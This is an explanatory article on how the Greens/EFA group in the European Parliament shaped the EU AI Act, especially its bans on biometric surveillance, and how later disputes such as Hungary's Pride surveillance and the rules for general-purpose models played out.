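# Greens/EFA and the EU AI Act

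## The group, its negotiators and its campaign before the negotiations

The Greens/European Free Alliance (Greens/EFA) is a political group in the European Parliament, the elected chamber that makes EU law together with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The group helped negotiate the Artificial Intelligence Act, the EU's general law on AI, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which entered into force in August 2024. It did not lead Parliament's work on the law. What influence it had came through two negotiators and a campaign against facial recognition in public places that started before the Commission proposed the law.

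### Members and negotiators

Most members of the group come from national Green parties. The European Free Alliance members come from regionalist and independence parties, such as Catalonia's Esquerra Republicana. The group also includes two smaller families, Volt and the Pirates. Volt is a party that runs in several countries on one programme, while the Pirate parties grew out of protests against copyright enforcement and online surveillance. One German and three Czech Pirates sat in the group from 2019 to 2024. The Pirates can vote differently from the rest of the group, and they later voted against the finished AI Act.

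The group began the 2019–2024 term with 74 of 751 seats. After its British members left with Brexit, it had around 70 of 705, which made it the fourth-largest group for part of the term. The 2024 election reduced it to 53 of 720 seats and sixth place, with only one Pirate member remaining.

Greens/EFA held a tenth of the seats, too few to pass or block anything alone. Its likely partners on surveillance were the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the liberal group Renew Europe and The Left. Together the four groups held about half of Parliament. The largest group, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), leaned towards careful development of surveillance technology, according to *Biometric and behavioural mass surveillance in EU member states* (2021), a study by Ragazzi, Kuskonmaz and colleagues that Greens/EFA commissioned. A ban on facial recognition therefore needed nearly every liberal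 vote, or some votes from the right.

Two committees led jointly on the Act, and the group had a negotiator in each. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, covered the civil liberties committee (LIBE). He also sat on the legal affairs and foreign affairs committees, according to Heinrich Böll Stiftung's profile *Sergey Lagodinsky*. Kim van Sparrentak, from the Dutch party GroenLinks, covered the internal market committee (IMCO). Patrick Breyer, the German Pirate, also sat on LIBE and led the group's surveillance campaign, but he was not one of the two negotiators.

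### What a shadow rapporteur can do

For each bill, the responsible committee picks a rapporteur, the member who leads Parliament's work on it. The other political groups each name a shadow rapporteur to negotiate for them. Because two committees shared the AI Act, it had two rapporteurs: Brando Benifei of S&D for IMCO and Dragoş Tudorache of Renew for LIBE. Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak were the shadow rapporteurs for Greens/EFA.

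The rapporteurs write a draft report, and members then table amendments to it. They tabled more than 3,000 on the AI Act. That is too many to vote on one at a time, so the rapporteurs and shadows meet, often for months, to merge them into compromise amendments. Most of a small group's influence lies in these meetings. A rapporteur wants a broad majority and will change wording in exchange for support, so a shadow can win more when the rapporteur needs their group's votes. If S&D, Renew and the EPP already agree, the Greens have little leverage.

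The committees vote next, and then the full Parliament, where a group can table amendments in its own name or ask for a separate vote on a single passage. The adopted text becomes Parliament's mandate for the trilogues, the closed negotiations with the Council and the Commission. The rapporteurs speak for Parliament there, and the shadow rapporteurs attend and can press them to defend its position, but the member states also have to agree. Parliament then votes on the negotiated text as a whole, when a group can vote against the deal but has little chance of changing it.

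All this favours a group that has settled its demands early and found partners for them before the drafting starts.

### The Commission's proposal

Parliament took positions on AI well before it had a bill. In October 2020 it adopted three resolutions, on ethics, civil liability and intellectual property, with rapporteurs from S&D, the EPP and Renew. A model law attached to the ethics resolution would have let public authorities use remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily traits) for purposes of substantial public interest. On 20 January 2021, in a resolution mostly about military and other state uses of AI, Parliament invited the Commission to consider a moratorium on facial recognition. Ragazzi and colleagues sorted the positions of the time into active promotion, support with safeguards, moratorium and ban. They placed the Commission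 under support with safeguards and Parliament under moratorium, and described the Greens as the loudest parliamentary voice for a ban.

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021 and sorted AI by risk. It wanted to ban a short list of practices: harmful subliminal manipulation, exploiting the weaknesses of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live ("real-time") remote biometric identification by police in publicly accessible spaces. A longer list of uses, in fields such as hiring, education, credit, policing and border control, would count as high-risk and stay legal, subject to requirements for risk management, documentation and human oversight. These uses included remote biometric identification from recordings ("post") and lie detectors for police and border guards. Providers of chatbots and deepfake tools would mainly have to make sure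 people knew they were dealing with AI or AI-generated content. Nearly all other AI would carry no new obligations.

The group answered the same day, in Greens/EFA's *Commission proposal on AI good first step* (2021). Van Sparrentak called the proposal an essential first step that "lacks bite in crucial places". She wanted bans on manipulation by social media platforms and on surveillance of workers, certification for every high-risk application, and a way for people to complain to authorities. She worried about complaints because she thought slow authorities had let big platforms off under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Breyer's part of the release was about cameras, and he called the procedural conditions for police facial recognition "a mere smokescreen".

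Breyer also said that the proposal would bring facial recognition in public spaces to the entire Union. This was an overstatement, because the Commission left each member state to decide whether to use the exceptions at all. Three years later, Greens/EFA's *Protecting Privacy* described the final Act in the same terms. A more defensible version of the worry is the political one that a government that wants such cameras will find it easier to introduce them once EU law lists the conditions.

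### The poll

Breyer's release also said that the proposal went against the will of most Europeans, and the group had a poll to support this. Breyer wrote in Greens/EFA's *Why we must stop biometric surveillance in the EU* (2021) that Commission officials had told the group that only a small minority in the Commission's consultation favoured a ban, and that the group had commissioned the poll to "prove them wrong".

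YouGov ran the poll in ten EU countries in March 2021. Of the respondents who took a position, 55% opposed facial recognition in public spaces, as did 61% of those aged 18 to 34, according to Patrick Breyer's *Majority of Respondents to European Poll and Greens/EFA Call on Commission*. The announcements by Breyer and the group do not include the wording of the question, the list of countries, the sample sizes or the share of undecided people.

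The last omission matters most, because the 55% excludes everyone without a view. If more than about 9% of respondents took no position, opponents were under half of all those asked. With 20% undecided, opponents would be 44%. The poll therefore supports the claim that more people opposed it than supported it among those with an opinion, but not the group's claim that "a majority of Europeans" opposed it.

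Other surveys suggest that public opinion depends on what is asked. ECNL (2022), a legal organisation that works for civil society, published a poll in 12 EU countries in which 49% of respondents were uncomfortable with facial recognition in public spaces. Biometric Update's *75% of Europeans support police and military use of AI* describes a 2024 survey by IE University in Madrid of more than 3,000 people in ten European countries. Nearly three-quarters supported police and military use of AI, including facial recognition and biometric surveillance. People who are uncomfortable with facial recognition in public spaces may well still want the police to have it.

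The Commission's consultation is also weak evidence of support for a ban. Breyer quoted a leaked draft in which the Commission counted a "large majority" for a ban, specific EU rules or other limits. That majority includes both people who wanted a ban and people who would have accepted a guideline.

### The study of member states

The group's second piece of evidence was a study by five academics, Ragazzi and colleagues, which it commissioned in February 2021 and published that October. They worked mainly from documents, interviewed people remotely for some of the cases, and did no testing of their own. Their case chapters cover Brussels airport, a neighbourhood in Rotterdam, Nice, three German sites (Hamburg, Mannheim and Berlin's Südkreuz station) and Hungary.

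Only some of the cases involve facial recognition, and Rotterdam's is arguably not biometric at all. In 2017 the police at Brussels airport acquired four cameras with facial recognition software without the knowledge of the body that supervises police data. That body later found that the deployment did not meet the legal conditions. Police in Hamburg ran facial recognition on images from the 2017 G20 protests. In Mannheim, 68 cameras fed software designed to detect conspicuous behaviour. The Rotterdam streetlamps recorded sound and images but no characteristics specific to an individual, and when the trial ended in March 2021 they had not gathered enough data to teach a computer what a suspicious path looks like.

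The researchers called deployments of remote biometric identification in Europe "primarily experimental and localised". They saw the danger in how separate systems could be connected. Eleven of the 27 member states already searched biometric databases with facial recognition in criminal investigations, seven more were about to, and police kept piloting live systems that could one day connect to those databases. Breyer announced the study under the title *Greens/EFA study reveals alarming expansion of Biometric Mass Surveillance in Europe*. Greens/EFA also made a stronger claim than the researchers about Hungary. Ragazzi and colleagues wrote of infrastructure that "potentially allows" centralised mass surveillance, while Greens/EFA's *Facial recognition in European cities* (2021) described 35,000 cameras already working as one searchable system, with 6,000 matches, 250 stop-and-searches and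 four arrests.

The study's main recommendation was to prohibit remote biometric identification in public spaces, both live and on recordings, even when police are looking for one named person. It opposed live searches because the software has to scan every face in a crowd to find one. For recordings, the researchers argued that the harm could be greater, since investigators can pool footage from many sources. They were less consistent on this point, writing elsewhere in the report that forensic facial recognition is not remote biometric identification "per se". The group's own study therefore did not fully clear up the distinction between live and recorded footage, which became one of the hardest points in the negotiations.

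The study was also not independent of the campaign. For the French entries on the accompanying map, the researchers used data from Technopolice, a project they list among the supporters of a ban. They disclosed this source, and using it does not make the cases wrong, but the report is best read as a well-documented brief for one side. Le Métayer (2022), in *Mapping the Use of Facial Recognition in Public Spaces in Europe*, adopted the French data protection authority's view that "facial recognition" is a catch-all term and that an informed debate has to consider its uses one by one. The group's campaign page, *Fighting for a ban on biometric mass surveillance in public spaces*, made one such distinction by exempting phone unlocking and other checks that a person is who they say they are.

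### Allies outside and inside Parliament

Digital rights groups were the first to demand a ban. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of these groups, called for one in May 2020. That November, activists launched the Reclaim Your Face campaign, as Statewatch reported in *New campaign demands EU-wide ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*. The campaign then opened a European Citizens' Initiative, a petition that obliges the Commission to respond, though not to legislate, if a million people sign. Greens/EFA promoted the petition and also ran its own campaign, with hearings, a cinema advert and a video game in which the player dodges surveillance cameras. The petition did not reach a million signatures.

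The group had more success inside Parliament. Breyer was its shadow rapporteur on a resolution about the use of AI by police and courts, which Parliament adopted in October 2021 by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. The resolution called for a ban on biometric processing by law enforcement that leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces, and for a ban on AI-based predictive policing. Opponents tried to remove the first ban but were outvoted, Biometric Update reported. Members also asked for an end to EU funding for such technology, according to Greens/EFA's *Europäisches Parlament stimmt für Verbot biometrischer Massenüberwachung* (2021). The resolution was not binding, but within a year Parliament had moved from asking about a moratorium to asking for a ban, while it was considering the AI Act. The group published its study about two weeks after the vote, so the study cannot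 have influenced the result.

Greens/EFA's *European Parliament votes for ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2021) cites "error rates of up to 99%". The figure makes sense as the share of alarms that point at innocent people, which can be very high even when the software rarely errs. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera, ten of them wanted. If the system catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it raises about 1,000 false alarms and eight true ones. More than 99% of its alarms are then wrong, although it judged 99% of the passers-by correctly. The argument against such a system holds up, but "error rate" is a misleading name for the share of alarms that are false.

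The group also had less combative interests. Parliament's special committee on AI in a digital age (AIDA) was preparing a broad, non-binding report under the EPP's Axel Voss, and Damian Boeselager of Volt tabled amendments for Greens/EFA. Several appear in the European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021). In his draft, Voss preferred a board of existing authorities to a "costly" new EU agency for AI, which some S&D members wanted. Boeselager deleted the preference but kept the call for a well-resourced enforcement mechanism, which left the question open. The Greens and the EPP were close on regulatory sandboxes, where developers test products under supervision without the rules being strictly applied. Boeselager added support for them in words that largely match an amendment from Voss and other EPP members.

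The group kept building its majority on surveillance. While Parliament was still working out its position on the Act, ten members from several groups hosted an event with Reclaim Your Face, by then a coalition of 76 organisations. Breyer moderated the event and described it in *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*. Benifei, the S&D rapporteur, promised to seek a complete ban, covering private as well as public spaces and recordings as well as live video. Svenja Hahn, Renew's shadow in IMCO, backed a ban but doubted that it would survive, because member states wanted the tools. She asked the organisations to put pressure on governments at home. Lagodinsky said that Renew accepted a ban on mass surveillance but had not yet agreed to a list of what the ban should cover.

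### The iBorderCtrl lawsuit

Breyer had meanwhile been fighting in court over iBorderCtrl, a research project that tested an automated lie detector for travellers entering the EU. According to AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl*, the project ran from September 2016 to August 2019, and the EU paid its entire budget of about €4.5 million.

A traveller would log on at home, upload a passport image and answer questions from an animated border guard while a webcam filmed their face. Software looked for "micro gestures" that supposedly reveal lying. At the border, an officer scanned a code and saw a score, along with the results of other checks. For The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019), a reporter tried the system at the Serbian-Hungarian border. She answered truthfully, but it marked four of her 16 answers as false. The developers had claimed 75% accuracy based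 on a test with 32 people, among whom white Europeans and men were over-represented. In the official project summary, CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, the consortium reported that pilots with Hungarian, Latvian and Greek border officers had validated the basic concept, but it gave no accuracy figure.

Breyer asked the EU's research agency for the project's papers, including its legal and ethical assessments and its results. The agency released some in January 2019 and withheld the rest to protect the commercial interests of the companies and institutes involved. Breyer sued, and on 15 December 2021 the EU's General Court annulled part of the refusal. As the law firm De Bandt explains in *Breyer Case*, the judges found that the agency had not fully examined the request for documents on the project's authorisation, and had not given enough access to those on how it was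 carried out. They also recognised a public interest in democratic oversight of surveillance technology, which EDRi welcomed in *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments*.

The papers Patrick Breyer most wanted remained confidential. The public could read general discussion of whether such technology is reliable, ethical and lawful. But according to Breyer's summary of the ruling, commercial interests still justified withholding discussion of the same questions about iBorderCtrl in particular, including its false positives and the risk of discrimination.

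Breyer appealed, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 7 September 2023, while the AI Act was in trilogue. But according to De Bandt, the Court also held that the lower judges had erred in law by treating the participants' duty to respect fundamental rights as an answer to the public's interest in checking whether they had done so. The error did not change the outcome because that reasoning was a side argument. Breyer published the documents he had won in 2021 under the headline *Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*. The headline is fair for the first judgment but reflects little of the second. He added that the papers proved everyone involved had known the lie detector would be illegal to use, and that the group was also fighting such technology in the AI Act negotiations.

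## Bans on facial recognition, emotion recognition and predictive policing

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the uses of AI that the EU forbids. The Commission proposed a short list, with exceptions for the police. Parliament made it longer and stricter in June 2023, but the member states restored most of the exceptions in the trilogues. Greens/EFA pushed for more bans throughout, and its members disagreed about whether to vote for the final text.

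### What the group asked for

Parltrack's *Activities of Sergey LAGODINSKY related to 2021/0106(COD)*, part of an online archive of parliamentary records, lists 601 amendments under Lagodinsky's name. One from March 2022 built on the Commission's statement that live facial recognition by police can make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from demonstrating, adding, "Such AI systems should be therefore prohibited." Others deleted the passages on authorisation, limits in time and place, and each member state's freedom to decide whether to allow such searches, all of which a complete ban would have made unnecessary.

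Greens/EFA's *Protecting Privacy* explains that the group first wanted to ban identification from recordings as well, and later asked for very strict limits on it. The group also addressed less prominent uses, such as e-proctoring software, which watches students for signs of cheating in online exams. In one amendment, Lagodinsky called this "an unacceptable risk to the fundamental rights of students and pupils" and asked for a ban, but the final Act classes it as high-risk.

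The table tracks six practices through the negotiations. Biometric categorisation means sorting people into groups by their bodily traits, and predictive policing means estimating who will commit a crime or where one will happen.

| Practice | Commission, April 2021 | Greens/EFA | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live remote biometric identification in public spaces | Ban for police, with exceptions | Full ban | Full ban, for police and everyone else | Ban for police, with exceptions |
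| Identification from recordings | High-risk | Ban, later very strict limits | Ban, except for serious crimes with a judge's approval | High-risk, with limits on police searches |
| Emotion recognition | Duty to inform people; police and border lie detectors high-risk | Ban that includes police lie detectors | Ban in policing, border control, work and education | Ban in work and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
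| Biometric categorisation | Duty to inform people | Wider ban than the final one | Ban for sensitive or protected traits | Ban on inferring race, religion, sexual orientation and some other traits, with an exception for police |
| Predictive policing | High-risk | Ban | Ban on predictions from profiling, including location and past offences | Ban on predictions about a person based solely on profiling or personality traits |
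| Social scoring | Ban for public authorities | Support for a ban | Ban for everyone | Ban for everyone |

Article 5 also covers harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, which were both in the Commission's draft. Parliament added a ban on building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, and it survived the trilogues. (A ban on "nudifier" apps followed in 2026.)

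### The votes of 14 June 2023

Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (Euronews, 2023). The EPP had tried to add exceptions to the ban on live identification for cases such as missing children and terrorist threats, but the plenary rejected them. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member, voted against the whole text and objected to its rules on facial recognition. Nine months later she voted for the final Act, which included the exceptions.

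The group also lost a vote that day on banning automated behavioural surveillance. Patrick Breyer's *Historic vote* (2023) reports 277 votes in favour, 306 against and 38 abstentions, so the ban would have passed if 15 of the members who opposed it had voted in favour. Behavioural surveillance systems, like the cameras in Mannheim that the group's study had described, look for conduct that software treats as suspicious, and they need not identify anyone.

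The Greens/EFA press release *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023) announced that members had voted to "fully ban biometric mass surveillance in Europe's public spaces". That is true only if "biometric mass surveillance" means live identification, and the group used the term more broadly. In *Protecting Privacy*, Greens/EFA objected to technology that judges people "abnormal" by how they dress, look or act, and described systems in France and Hamburg as "behavioural mass surveillance". By that standard, Parliament had rejected part of the ban. It had also allowed police to search recordings with a judge's approval. Breyer's own release was more accurate because it reported the defeat in its second sentence.

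In the Greens/EFA release, Lagodinsky also called the bans on biometric mass surveillance, emotion recognition, predictive policing and AI that recognises gender or sexual orientation a big win for the group. "All of these bans were not part of the Commission proposal", he said. Most of them were new, but the Commission had proposed a weaker ban on live identification. Greens/EFA also did not produce the longer list alone. The rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, had already put a ban on predictive policing in their draft report of April 2022.

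### The December 2023 deal

The last trilogue ended on 8 December 2023 after more than 37 hours, according to Agence Europe. In Reuters' *EU clinches deal on landmark AI Act* (2023), Svenja Hahn, Renew's shadow rapporteur, blamed resistance from member states for the failure to get a complete ban on live identification. She said only the German government, which then included the Greens, had called for one.

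Under the deal, police can use live identification only if their country passes a law that allows it. The law can permit searches for three purposes: to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to counter a specific and imminent threat to life or a threat of a terrorist attack; and to locate suspects in 16 types of serious crime, such as murder, rape and drug trafficking, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

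Before using a system, the police must assess its effects on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. A court or an independent administrative authority must then approve each use, and the search must keep to the time, area and people strictly necessary. In an emergency the police can start at once but must request approval within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. The police must notify the national data protection and market surveillance authorities of each use, and they cannot rely on a match alone to take a decision that harms someone.

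In *Protecting Privacy*, Greens/EFA overstated one of these safeguards, describing it as registration of each use in a public database. The police register the system rather than each use, in a closed part of the database. AlgorithmWatch's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint analysis with other civil society groups, called this exception the database's major shortcoming because it keeps journalists, researchers and the people affected from checking what the police use.

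The rules for recordings are looser. Police can search footage for a particular suspect in any criminal offence. They generally need approval, which they can request up to 48 hours after starting. They don't need it to first identify a potential suspect from facts linked to the crime. They must document each search and report on them annually. Greens/EFA wanted to restrict searches to serious crimes but failed. The group presented the high-risk classification of this technology as a compromise, but the Commission had proposed the same classification in 2021. The negotiations added the limits on how police may search. AlgorithmWatch and its partners considered these limits easy to get around, and argued that letting police search on suspicion of any crime is less strict than existing EU data protection law.

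### Searching for one person

Patrick Breyer objected mainly that exceptions defeat a ban on live identification. As the group's study had argued, a search for one person still scans everyone, and there are always wanted people. According to Greens/EFA, in 2021 alone courts sought more than 6,000 people suspected of the listed offences under European Arrest Warrants, which ask other member states to arrest and hand over a person. Breyer concluded in *Pirates don’t support flawed AI Act* that governments could put any public space in Europe under permanent surveillance on these grounds.

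He was right about the scanning, but the conclusion about permanent surveillance is weaker. Police with an arrest warrant must still persuade an authority that a camera search is strictly necessary at a certain place and time, which is hard without some reason to think the suspect will be there. But the Act does not limit the number of searches or rule out renewing them, so how much scanning it allows will depend on national laws and on how readily judges approve requests.

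The group's negotiators had two replies. One was that member states can pass stricter laws on both live searches and searches of recordings. Greens/EFA said the Act makes this clear thanks to its efforts. The Commission's draft would have stopped member states from restricting AI further unless the Act explicitly allowed it. Parltrack records an early proposal by Lagodinsky to let them add restrictions to protect people's rights and freedoms. The final Act lets them do so for remote biometric identification, but this is of little use to people whose own government wants to use it.

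The other reply was that the negotiators had improved the draft. In the group's press release on the final vote, Lagodinsky said that protections against facial recognition "could have been more robust" but that the group had managed to "substantially improve" the Commission's proposal. This is a fair description of the conditions on live searches. The Commission had already proposed prior authorisation, limits in time and place, and letting each member state choose whether to allow the searches. The negotiators added the rights assessment, the registration and the notifications. They also halved the list of offences from 32 to 16 and required those offences to carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three. But the final Act permits live searches for much the same purposes as the draft did.

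### Police, borders and national security

Parliament also had to give up parts of the other bans, mostly where they would have restricted police and border guards. The clearest case is emotion recognition, which employers and schools may not use but police and border authorities may, subject to the high-risk rules. An automated lie detector like iBorderCtrl, which Breyer had gone to court over, therefore remains legal, although Parliament's text would have banned it. Greens/EFA named police lie detection as an example of what it had failed to stop. AlgorithmWatch and its partners said the difference in treatment showed a willingness to test the most intrusive systems on the most marginalised people.

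The ban on biometric categorisation also has an exception for police work. Breyer was referring to this exception when he warned of "racial classification". The final list of forbidden inferences omits gender, whose inclusion Lagodinsky had counted among the wins of June 2023. The ban on predictive policing does not cover forecasts about places, or systems that help an officer assess a suspect from facts linked to a crime.

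The Act does not apply to AI that governments or companies develop or use exclusively for national security. Governments base this exemption on the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states. AlgorithmWatch and its partners replied that the EU's Court of Justice does not accept such a blanket exemption, and that each case needs its own assessment. They feared that a government could invoke national security to introduce mass biometric surveillance without the Act's safeguards.

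The Act also gives migration authorities more leeway. Border checkpoints do not count as publicly accessible spaces, so the ban on live identification does not apply there. Lagodinsky said in March 2024 that the Act treats AI for migration purposes as high-risk and imposes obligations on it, but this is true only of the uses the Act lists. AlgorithmWatch and its partners pointed out that the list omits fingerprint scanners and tools that forecast migration in order to prevent it. The EU's large migration databases do not have to comply until 2030. The coalition also criticised the Act for letting European companies export systems that it bans at home.

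### The vote of 13 March 2024

The IMCO and LIBE committees approved the deal on 13 February 2024 by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. The full Parliament approved it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. In Greens/EFA, 58 members voted for the Act, six voted against and none abstained, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Act* page on HowTheyVote.eu, which compiles Parliament's voting records.

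The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024) lists the six as Benoît Biteau, Patrick Breyer, Damien Carême, Markéta Gregorová, Marcel Kolaja and Mikuláš Peksa. Breyer, Gregorová, Kolaja and Peksa were the group's four Pirates. Biteau and Carême were French members from outside the Pirate parties, so the Pirates' explanation of their vote cannot be assumed to apply to all six. Opposition was much stronger in The Left, where 21 of the 29 members who voted rejected the Act. Hahn, who had said in December that the negotiators "succeeded in preventing biometric mass surveillance", abstained.

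Lagodinsky called the Act "a quantum leap towards ethical and sustainable AI governance". On the same day, Patrick Breyer called it "an instruction manual for governments to roll out biometric mass surveillance" in his *Pirates*. In the same piece, Kolaja said the Act "explicitly legalises" a tool it should have banned. He welcomed the rules on e-proctoring, which he had helped negotiate, but thought the negatives outweighed the positives.

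Kolaja's claim overstates the law, since each country still decides whether to allow live identification. Rejecting the Act would have removed its restrictions and left the matter to national and data protection law, as before. The Pirates' political argument is harder to dismiss, and Greens/EFA had itself reported the fear that governments would treat the conditions as an instruction manual. The disagreement was therefore largely about tactics. Lagodinsky thought the limits were worth having, while the Pirates did not want Parliament to approve the exceptions.

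### Hungary and Budapest Pride

Breyer had named Hungary's government as one that could abuse the Act. A year later, on 18 March 2025, the Hungarian parliament changed its laws on assembly, minor offences and facial recognition. The changes effectively banned Pride marches and made taking part in a banned march an infraction, according to the legal analysis *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights*. Police could previously use facial recognition only for infractions that carried a custodial sentence, but Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY* reported that they could now use it for any infraction, even jaywalking.

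The AI Act's bans had taken effect six weeks earlier. Live identification of people at a banned march fits none of the permitted purposes, and Benifei, the S&D rapporteur, told Euronews (2025) that the plan was illegal and would be the "first big test" of the Act. In *Protecting Privacy*, Greens/EFA had already called for opponents to challenge in court any national law that allowed live identification in public spaces.

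According to heise online's *Pride parades*, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would not hesitate to act. By May 2025 it was more cautious. Its view, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*, was that legality under the Act would depend on whether the police identified people live or from recordings. This distinction was the weakness that the group had tried to remove. The limits on searching recordings belong to the high-risk rules, which did not yet apply in 2025 and have since been postponed by the AI Omnibus. If the Hungarian police used only recordings, the Commission would have had to rely mainly on data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

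Hungary said its system did not work in real time. Civil liberties groups called this misleading, because the Act also counts identification after a short delay as real-time, to prevent such evasion. ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* called for infringement proceedings before another banned Pride march, in Pécs in October 2025. The Commission was still "assessing the reply provided by the Hungarian authorities" later, according to TrueQueer, an LGBTQ news site.

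The Budapest march had gone ahead in June 2025 despite being banned. Kárpáti's *Szabad a Pride, de érvényben maradtak a jogszabályok* summarised an EUobserver commentary that described trucks with biometric identification cameras around the march. The authorities opened proceedings against organisers, including the mayor of Budapest, but did not pursue people who had only attended. The case supports Breyer's warning about petty offences more than his image of a manual, because Hungary extended a 2015 facial recognition law and argued that the ban on live identification did not apply, rather than using the Act's exceptions for serious crime.

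The April 2026 election changed the situation before the Commission did. Viktor Orbán's government lost to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which won 141 of 199 seats, according to eucrim's *Hungary* (2026). The police accepted that June's march, although the 2025 rules on participation and facial recognition were still in force. On 13 October parliament voted to remove the anti-LGBTQ provisions from a 2021 "child protection" law, Lavers (2026) reported in *Hungarian lawmakers approve bill to remove anti-LGBTQ provisions from ‘child protection’ law*. The wider facial recognition powers are in separate laws, so the vote does not by itself take them away from the police.

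## Rules for AI models and high-risk systems

The bans cover a handful of practices, but most of the AI Act consists of duties for the companies that develop AI and the organisations that use it. As with the bans, Greens/EFA made large claims about these duties, and Parliament gave up part of what it had adopted in June 2023.

### Foundation models

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use, in fields such as hiring or policing, and had no rules for models that people can use for almost anything. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while Parliament was still working on its position. Members responded with Article 28b, a set of duties for what they called foundation models (European Parliament, 2024).

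Article 28b would have applied to every foundation model, large or small, including open-source ones. Before putting a model on the market, its provider would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. It would also have had to test the model extensively and register it in an EU database. Providers of generative models, which produce text, images or other content, would have had to build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

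In November 2023 Italy, France and Germany, three of the largest member states, tried to replace these duties with codes of conduct. Their paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing what the model can do, its limits and the results of tests for bias and security. A governance body could check the cards. The EU would impose no sanctions at first, but could introduce them later if developers repeatedly broke the codes and did not correct the problem.

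The three governments called this "mandatory self-regulation". In Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules*, Lagodinsky objected that self-regulation did not sufficiently address concerns about such powerful systems. He said Parliament's text would set transparent rules while leaving the technology room to develop in Europe. His party belonged to the German coalition government behind the paper, although Volker Wissing, the digital minister who welcomed it, was a liberal.

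The paper also opposed a compromise from Spain, which then chaired the Council and wanted stricter rules only for the most capable models. According to Brussels Signal, the three governments worried that customers would trust smaller European providers less if those providers faced lighter rules. By 27 November the talks had stalled. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that the Spanish presidency would not go beyond codes of conduct. Parliament's negotiators offered to accept a code if it came with some basic obligations and if models posing systemic risks faced binding rules on testing, cybersecurity and environmental impact. This offer meant they no longer insisted on applying all of Article 28b to every model.

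The final Act is close to that offer. It sets duties for all general-purpose AI models (its name for foundation models) and further duties for those with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs.

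By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a fragment of a word) of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need 6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion operations, or 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. With half as much text, it would be under. Computation is only a rough guide to danger, so a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. The Commission must also adjust the threshold when necessary, for example because better algorithms achieve more with the same computation.

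| Duty | Parliament, June 2023: all foundation models | Final Act: all general-purpose models | Final Act: added for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Identify and reduce risks | None | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Testing | Extensive testing, for example with independent experts | None | Evaluation, including adversarial testing |
| Documentation | For authorities and companies that build on the model | The same, except for open-source models | No open-source exception |
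| Training data | Checks for bias; summary of copyrighted data for generative models | Copyright policy and public summary of training content | Nothing further |
| Registration | EU database | None | Notice to the Commission, which publishes a list |
| Serious incidents | None in Article 28b | None | Reports to the AI Office |

After the final vote, van Sparrentak said in the Greens/EFA press release that the largest new models, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, "will now have to be fully tested before entering the EU". This is only partly true. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The Act's preamble indicates that they should do this particularly before a model's first release. But the Act does not define a full test, and providers run or commission the tests themselves and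 need no approval before releasing a model. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, can evaluate a model when it investigates a provider, but it does not have to test models before they enter the market.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the AI Omnibus, the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

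### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The rules for high-risk systems are further behind. For the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit and policing, the AI Omnibus postponed them to December 2027. National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules. The Commission's proposal placed nearly all the obligations on providers. Parliament wanted the organisations that use a system to examine its effects as well, since the same software can be harmful in some settings but not others.

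Under the European Parliament's Article 29a, almost every organisation using a system from the high-risk list would have had to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The only general exception was for critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and energy supply. The organisation would have had to check that the use was lawful, identify who would be affected, consider vulnerable groups and the environment, and draw up a detailed plan to reduce any harm. Without such a plan, it could not have used the system. It would also have had to notify the national authority and give bodies such as equality and consumer agencies six weeks to respond, although small and medium-sized companies could have skipped this consultation.

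The final Article 27 covers far fewer organisations. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to set prices for life and health insurance. A private employer that uses AI to choose between job applicants does not have to do the assessment.

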